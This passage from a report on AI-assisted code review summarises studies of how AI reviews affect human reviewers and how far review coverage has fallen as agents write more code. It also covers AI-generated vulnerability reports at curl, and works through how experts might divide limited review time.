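A team could give a developer an AI review to start from. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* with 29 people, 28 of them professional developers. The participants reviewed small Java and Python programs, mostly based on human-written code from public sources. The researchers had planted 48 problems in them, from wrong calculations to unnecessary duplication. Most of these problems made the code harder to maintain but didn't make it malfunction.

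Participants either reviewed a program from scratch, started from a review by ChatGPT (using GPT-4), or started from a review that named every planted problem. The researchers wrote the last type of review themselves but presented it as automatically generated, to test the effect of a much better AI reviewer. Each condition had 24 reviews.

| | From scratch | With ChatGPT's review | With the complete review |
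|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems found (median) | 50% | 50% | usually 100% |
| Problems reported per review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines commented on by the whole group | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time per review (mean) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

ChatGPT's review didn't help people find more of the planted problems. It identified 42% of them on average, and participants found few of the rest. For example, ChatGPT missed that a number-conversion program used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal, so it would turn 255 into 377 instead of FF. People who had the review did report extra problems, but these were mostly minor.

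Their attention also seems to have narrowed. They kept an average of 7.1 of ChatGPT's 8.8 points and added fewer than five of their own, while people working from scratch reported 7.7. As a group, they commented on fewer different lines. A team that starts from the same AI review may therefore lose some of the variety that makes a second reviewer useful.

The AI review didn't save time either. People given ChatGPT's review took 14 minutes longer on average, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. They had to read the comments and check them against the code.

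*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) describes the AI reviews in this experiment as counterproductive. This is a slight overstatement, because both groups found a median of 50% of the planted problems. With only 24 reviews in each condition, the experiment may also have been too small to detect a moderate benefit or harm.

In the experiments by OpenAI and by Tufano and colleagues, people added relatively little to the AI review they started from, which helps explain why the results differed. OpenAI's contractors improved because CriticGPT's reviews were much better than their own. The developers in the other experiment didn't improve with ChatGPT's reviews, which contained slightly fewer of the planted problems than developers found alone. Developers given the complete review instead found nearly all of the problems. A developer who starts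 from a current model's review would probably find more than the participants did in 2024, but might still overlook much of what the model missed.

Tufano and colleagues recommend reviewing the code before reading the AI review. This should keep the reviewer's search independent, though it won't save time and their experiment didn't test it. But they also describe an earlier experiment by Spadini and colleagues, in which existing review comments helped 85 participants notice certain types of bug they would otherwise have missed.

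Evidence from companies mostly concerns time and preferences. In late 2024, Meta ran a randomized trial in which an AI suggested patches in response to reviewers' comments. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports that reviewers spent 5.5% more time looking at a change when they were shown these patches, apparently because they felt responsible for checking the AI's code too. Meta removed the delay by showing the patches only to the code's author by default.

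*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports that developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar generally preferred getting an AI review at the start to asking an AI questions as they went, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Their preference doesn't show that they found more defects that way.

Another approach is to have the AI point out the riskiest parts of a large change. In *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026), a tool called Spotlight was 3.3 times as likely as a basic AI reviewer to include the location of a real defect among its top five findings. It took under a minute, while the basic reviewer took nearly six. But its precision and recall were modest, so a person who read only the highlighted parts would miss defects elsewhere.

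### What still needs a person in late 2026

It makes sense to have an AI reviewer look for familiar flaws in short pieces of code before an expert does. Several models have done this fairly well, and a flaw they miss does no more harm than it would have without them. The evidence is weaker for large codebases, where the Airbnb results varied widely between models and tasks. Newer models may do better, but that evaluation didn't include them.

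People still have to supply rules that the code doesn't contain. A model can detect that an invoice page has no ownership check, but a person may need to tell it whether an accountant should be able to see every customer's invoices. This will probably remain necessary, because even a very capable reviewer can't read a decision that nobody has written down. But the direct evidence is limited to examples like Airbnb's confidential fields.

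People also have to confirm serious findings, at least until a working test can do so. The Mythos checks are encouraging, but about one in eleven of the reviewed reports was wrong, and the error rate among the unchecked reports is unknown. A failing test might be enough to confirm an ordinary bug without a security specialist. A maintainer still has to resolve disagreements about intended behaviour.

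How much a person's own search adds after a strong AI review is less certain. The experiments with AI-written reviews used 2024 models and mostly small programs, and none compared security specialists with current models on the same generated code. For now, a separate human search is most worthwhile where a missed flaw would do serious harm, such as in code that handles payments or medical records. The reviewer should do at least part of that search before reading the AI's comments.

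## Can expert review keep up with the volume of generated code?

Experts can't review all the code that agents now write, so teams have to choose what people read. At one software company, the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. Choosing well can nearly double the number of flaws that the same experts catch, but they will still miss many.

### A company that doubled its output

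In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to use AI to double their monthly merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By April 2026, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. The company's own developers reviewed the pull requests.

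| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| People reviewing | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| With an AI review | 19% | 84% |

Pull requests that received a review with comments fell to 21% of the total, but because the total had tripled, there were still about 1.7 times as many as before. Pull requests that no human reviewed rose from 11% to 32% of the total, which is roughly nine times as many. Most of the additional human reviews were approvals without a comment. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, but the records don't show which.

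The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and they weren't unusually likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it is little evidence about security, because a security flaw can go unnoticed while the code appears to work. For example, if an invoice page works for every customer but also shows other people's invoices, developers won't reverse the change until someone discovers the flaw.

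AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer from first human review to merging, after He and colleagues adjusted for the author, the month and the size of the change. The company did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new codebases, so its volume probably grew more than most companies' did.

### What the records of open-source projects show

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that coding agents had submitted to popular GitHub projects. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, 22.7% had comments only from AI reviewers, and only 15.9% showed any human participation.

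People may have read some of the other 84%, because a maintainer who reads every line and merges without comment leaves the same record as one who reads nothing. AI authorship may not be the main reason for the low figure. In projects with pull requests from both agents and humans, people took part in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the humans'.

About 26% of human comments on the agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failed check, compared with fewer than 2% on human pull requests. Counting every human comment as a review therefore overstates how much people evaluate agents' code.

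In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that over half of the merged agent pull requests in their sample had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the 14% typical of human pull requests. However, for 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent to write it, compared with 21.5% for human ones. Agents' code gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

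*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) provides the most recent measurements, comparing early 2024 with the three quarters up to June 2026 in open-source AI projects at 224 organizations. For pull requests with no detected AI use, the share reviewed by another person stayed at about 80%. The share for AI-assisted pull requests was typically eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight. The clear fall was among 42 accounts that used automation to submit hundreds of pull requests a quarter. The share of their pull requests reviewed by people fell from about half in early 2024 to below 30%.

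By June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for AI-assisted code and 46% for other code. The typical regular contributor was submitting nearly three times as much code, so the rate would have fallen by roughly this much if reviewers had written as many comments as before. The drop could mean that people read less closely, that AI reviewers now make the minor comments, or that more of the added lines are routine.

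Maintainers seem more cautious about security. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) identified 1,293 security-related pull requests by agents, about 4% of the agents' total. Maintainers merged these less often than the agents' other pull requests and took longer over them, though part of the longer time may have been spent waiting for review. Rejection was more closely associated with complicated code and wordy descriptions than with the security topic itself, so it isn't clear that maintainers were rejecting the least secure changes.

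### The load from vulnerability reports

AI-written vulnerability reports also take up the same experts' time, even though people wrote much of the code the reports concern. The best-documented case is curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, whose lead maintainer is Daniel Stenberg.

Until early 2026, curl ran a bug bounty through HackerOne, paying people who reported real vulnerabilities. AI-written reports with invented function names and imaginary flaws became so common that fewer than one report in twenty was valid, according to a summary of Stenberg's talk *Don’t Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*.

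The curl project stopped paying for reports on 1 February 2026 and moved them to GitHub. Fewer arrived, but Stenberg's weekly email *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026* mentions that some AI-written junk had already reached GitHub. In March, curl returned to HackerOne without the payments. According to SRLabs' *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck*, GitHub had made it harder to keep reports private, track abuse and publish invalid reports as invalid.

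The quality of reports then improved sharply. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), published in April, says that junk was no longer a problem and that 15% to 16% of reports were confirmed as vulnerabilities. But reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. If 100 reports used to contain five real vulnerabilities, the project now gets about 200 reports in the same time, and about 30 are real. The number that aren't vulnerabilities has also risen, from 95 to about 170. Many of those now identify ordinary bugs, which makes them more useful than before, but someone still has to read them.

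The end of the payments probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, since junk kept arriving in February. Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* quotes Stenberg as crediting mainly better tools. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including the Linux kernel and Django, told him they had seen the same trend. His poll was informal, but it makes curl's own rules a less likely cause.

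Stenberg wrote that by late May, curl was getting more than one vulnerability report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate (quoted in Willison, 2026). In June, he apologized to other contributors because reports of old vulnerabilities had kept him from reviewing their pull requests (*[Daniel's week] June 5, 2026*).

The project then refused all vulnerability reports for July (Stenberg, 2026, *curl summer of bliss*). In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) later called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. A break can keep maintainers from burning out, but attackers can still use the same tools to find the same flaws. The load may ease by itself if projects are working through a backlog of old bugs. A HAProxy developer commenting on Stenberg's April post thought they were, because some of the bugs reported there were more than ten years old.

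### What forty hours of review can catch

Suppose a company's agents produce 400 changes a week, of which 40 contain a flaw. Its experts have 40 hours for review and spend 15 minutes on each change, so they can read 160. They catch half of the flaws in the changes they read, and developers fix every flaw they catch.

If the experts pick 160 changes at random, they read 40% of all changes, including about 16 of the 40 flawed ones, and catch half of those, or 8. If they can pick the 160 so that they include 70% of the flawed changes, they read 28 flawed changes and catch 14.

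| Changes the experts read | Flawed changes among them | Caught | Released with a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 at random | 16 of 40 | 8 | 32 |
| 160 chosen by risk | 28 of 40 | 14 | 26 |
| 160 chosen perfectly | 40 of 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 160 at random, after the volume doubles | 16 of 80 | 8 | 72 |

Choosing which changes to review by risk catches 75% more flaws in the same number of hours, but most flawed changes still get through. Even if the experts reviewed every flawed change, half would get through, because they miss half of the flaws in the code they review. When the volume doubles, the experts catch as many flaws as before, so a team that counts only the flaws it catches would not notice that a larger share gets through.

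Both assumptions about the experts may be too optimistic. OpenAI's contractors took about 50 minutes to review each short piece of code, and at that pace 40 hours would cover 48 changes. A 50% detection rate is close to what developers achieved when told to look for security problems, but the rate for developers who weren't told to was 12%. At that lower rate, random selection would catch two flaws a week and selection by risk about three, so a team should probably improve its instructions to reviewers before it improves how it selects changes for review.

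### Four ways to divide the time

**Reviewing by risk** needs a rule for deciding which changes are dangerous. In the example, 17.5% of the 160 selected changes are flawed, compared with 5% of the rest, so the rule has to pick out changes that are three and a half times as likely as the others to contain a flaw. If the selected changes contained only 40% of the flawed ones, the rule would be no better than selecting at random.

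The obvious rule is to select any change for expert review if it touches logins, permissions, payments or personal data, but dangerous changes can look routine. One AI agent in the Airbnb evaluation skipped some vulnerable pull requests because they looked routine, and a person sorting changes by title could easily do the same. Agarwal and colleagues found practitioners who argue that risk rules also shorten waiting times, because routine changes no longer queue behind important ones. That seems likely, but the claim comes from blog posts and online discussions rather than measurements.

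**Smaller changes** are easier to understand. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. But splitting 400 changes into 800 halves gives the experts no more time. Splitting helps only if they catch more flaws per hour, which none of these studies measured. It can also hide a flaw that is visible only when the parts are read together. When an agent added an API key check to a new group of requests but not to 11 older handlers, a reviewer who saw only the new group would have seen correct code.

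Asking an agent to remove unnecessary code is a safer way to save reading time. Projects can also require more from whoever submits the change. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, respondents wanted AI-written pull requests to have a limited scope, a reason that fits the project, evidence beyond passing automated tests, and someone to maintain the code after it was merged. Without these, the reviewer has to do the submitter's work. The paper also cites a count of AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 74% required human involvement.

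With **AI screening first**, an AI reviewer reads all 400 changes and the experts check the ones it flags. Suppose it flags 20 of the 40 flawed changes, about the rate of the best agent on Airbnb's pull requests, and wrongly flags 60 sound ones. Checking these 80 changes takes 20 hours and confirms 20 flawed ones if the experts recognize every real flaw. In the other 20 hours, they read 80 of the unflagged changes at random and catch two or three more. The total of about 22 is more than the experts would catch without AI, even if they chose perfectly which changes to read, because the AI flags some flaws they would have missed.

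With 300 false alarms instead of 60, the experts could check only half of the flagged changes and would confirm about 10 flaws, barely more than with random selection. The benefit therefore depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, which the Airbnb evaluation didn't measure.

SRLabs, a security consultancy that sells code audits, recommends limiting the number of findings per pull request and requiring each one to come with a failing test, a short way to reproduce the flaw, or an argument that an outsider's data can reach the dangerous code. This evidence makes false alarms easier to reject. In its own audits, SRLabs has people study the code before they use AI so that they understand the system before sorting through reports, an approach better suited to an audit lasting weeks than to a queue of 400 changes.

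Experts who worked **only on design and threat models** would decide what must never happen and leave the code to agents and tests. For example, a rule that customers may see only their own invoices can be written as a test for every page, which then checks all later changes to those pages. In the example, ten hours of random review catches two flaws a week, so spending ten hours on such rules is worthwhile if the resulting tests stop more than two.

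But a correct design doesn't guarantee correct code. The request for the /safedir function stated the security rule exactly, and the code still broke it. To catch the error, someone had to read the line or think to test a path like /safedir_private. For changes to permissions, identity or payments, SRLabs therefore wants a written rule, at least one test of a forbidden action, and a reviewer who can explain the change without relying on a tool's output.

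### Should people stop reading code line by line?

Martin Monperrus, a software engineering researcher, thinks that "if AI produces, humans must not be the ones who check it." In his view, review works only when the reviewer and the author work at similar speeds. A model takes seconds to write the few hundred lines that a careful developer writes in a day, and hiring more reviewers can't close that gap.

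Some evidence supports him. Reviewers miss many of the flaws in the code they read, and at the company He and colleagues studied, humans approved about half of the pull requests without comment. When human review there became thinner, the share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise. If a review is only a quick approval, dropping it may lose very little, and nobody would mistake the approval for a check.

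Addy Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* describes the same change in speed but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Review used to keep up because senior engineers could read code faster than junior engineers could write it. Now that writing code takes little effort, Osmani argues, deciding whether to trust it is the most valuable skill in software.

Agents write code faster than people can read it, so people can't review everything, but reviewing a selected part may still be useful. The 160 changes in the example take 40 hours to review, however fast an agent wrote them. Low detection rates are also a weak reason to stop reviewing, since just telling reviewers to look for security problems can raise those rates considerably. Teams that replace human reviewers with AI can't assume that the models will catch what people miss, because both do badly on unwritten rules.

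People may also lose the ability to judge code if they stop reading it. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library were worse at understanding, reading and debugging code than those who didn't. Agarwal and colleagues offer a theory, still to be tested, of a vicious circle in which hurried reviews teach reviewers less and so make their later reviews worse.

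Bodkin and colleagues propose checking people's understanding directly through "comprehension audits", in which an independent auditor picks a piece of work and the people responsible have to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, releases that depend on that work stop until they can. The proposal is for companies developing the most advanced AI, and no company has tried it yet. The audits would test whether people understand a system's design and behaviour, but a team could pass and still have missed a flaw like the one in /safedir.

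The case for ending line-by-line review is strongest for routine changes that good tests cover, and weakest for short pieces of code that enforce a security rule. A team that divides its code this way should still read a random sample of the supposedly routine changes to check that they are safe. In the example, four of the 40 hours would cover 16 such changes a week. About 5% of them contain a flaw and the experts catch half of those, so it would take about 91 changes, or six weeks, to have a 90% chance of finding at least one. Those four hours would come out of the high-risk reviews, so the team would catch about one fewer flaw a week there. If the random sample turned up flaws as often as the high-risk group did, the team would know that its rule for sorting changes wasn't working.
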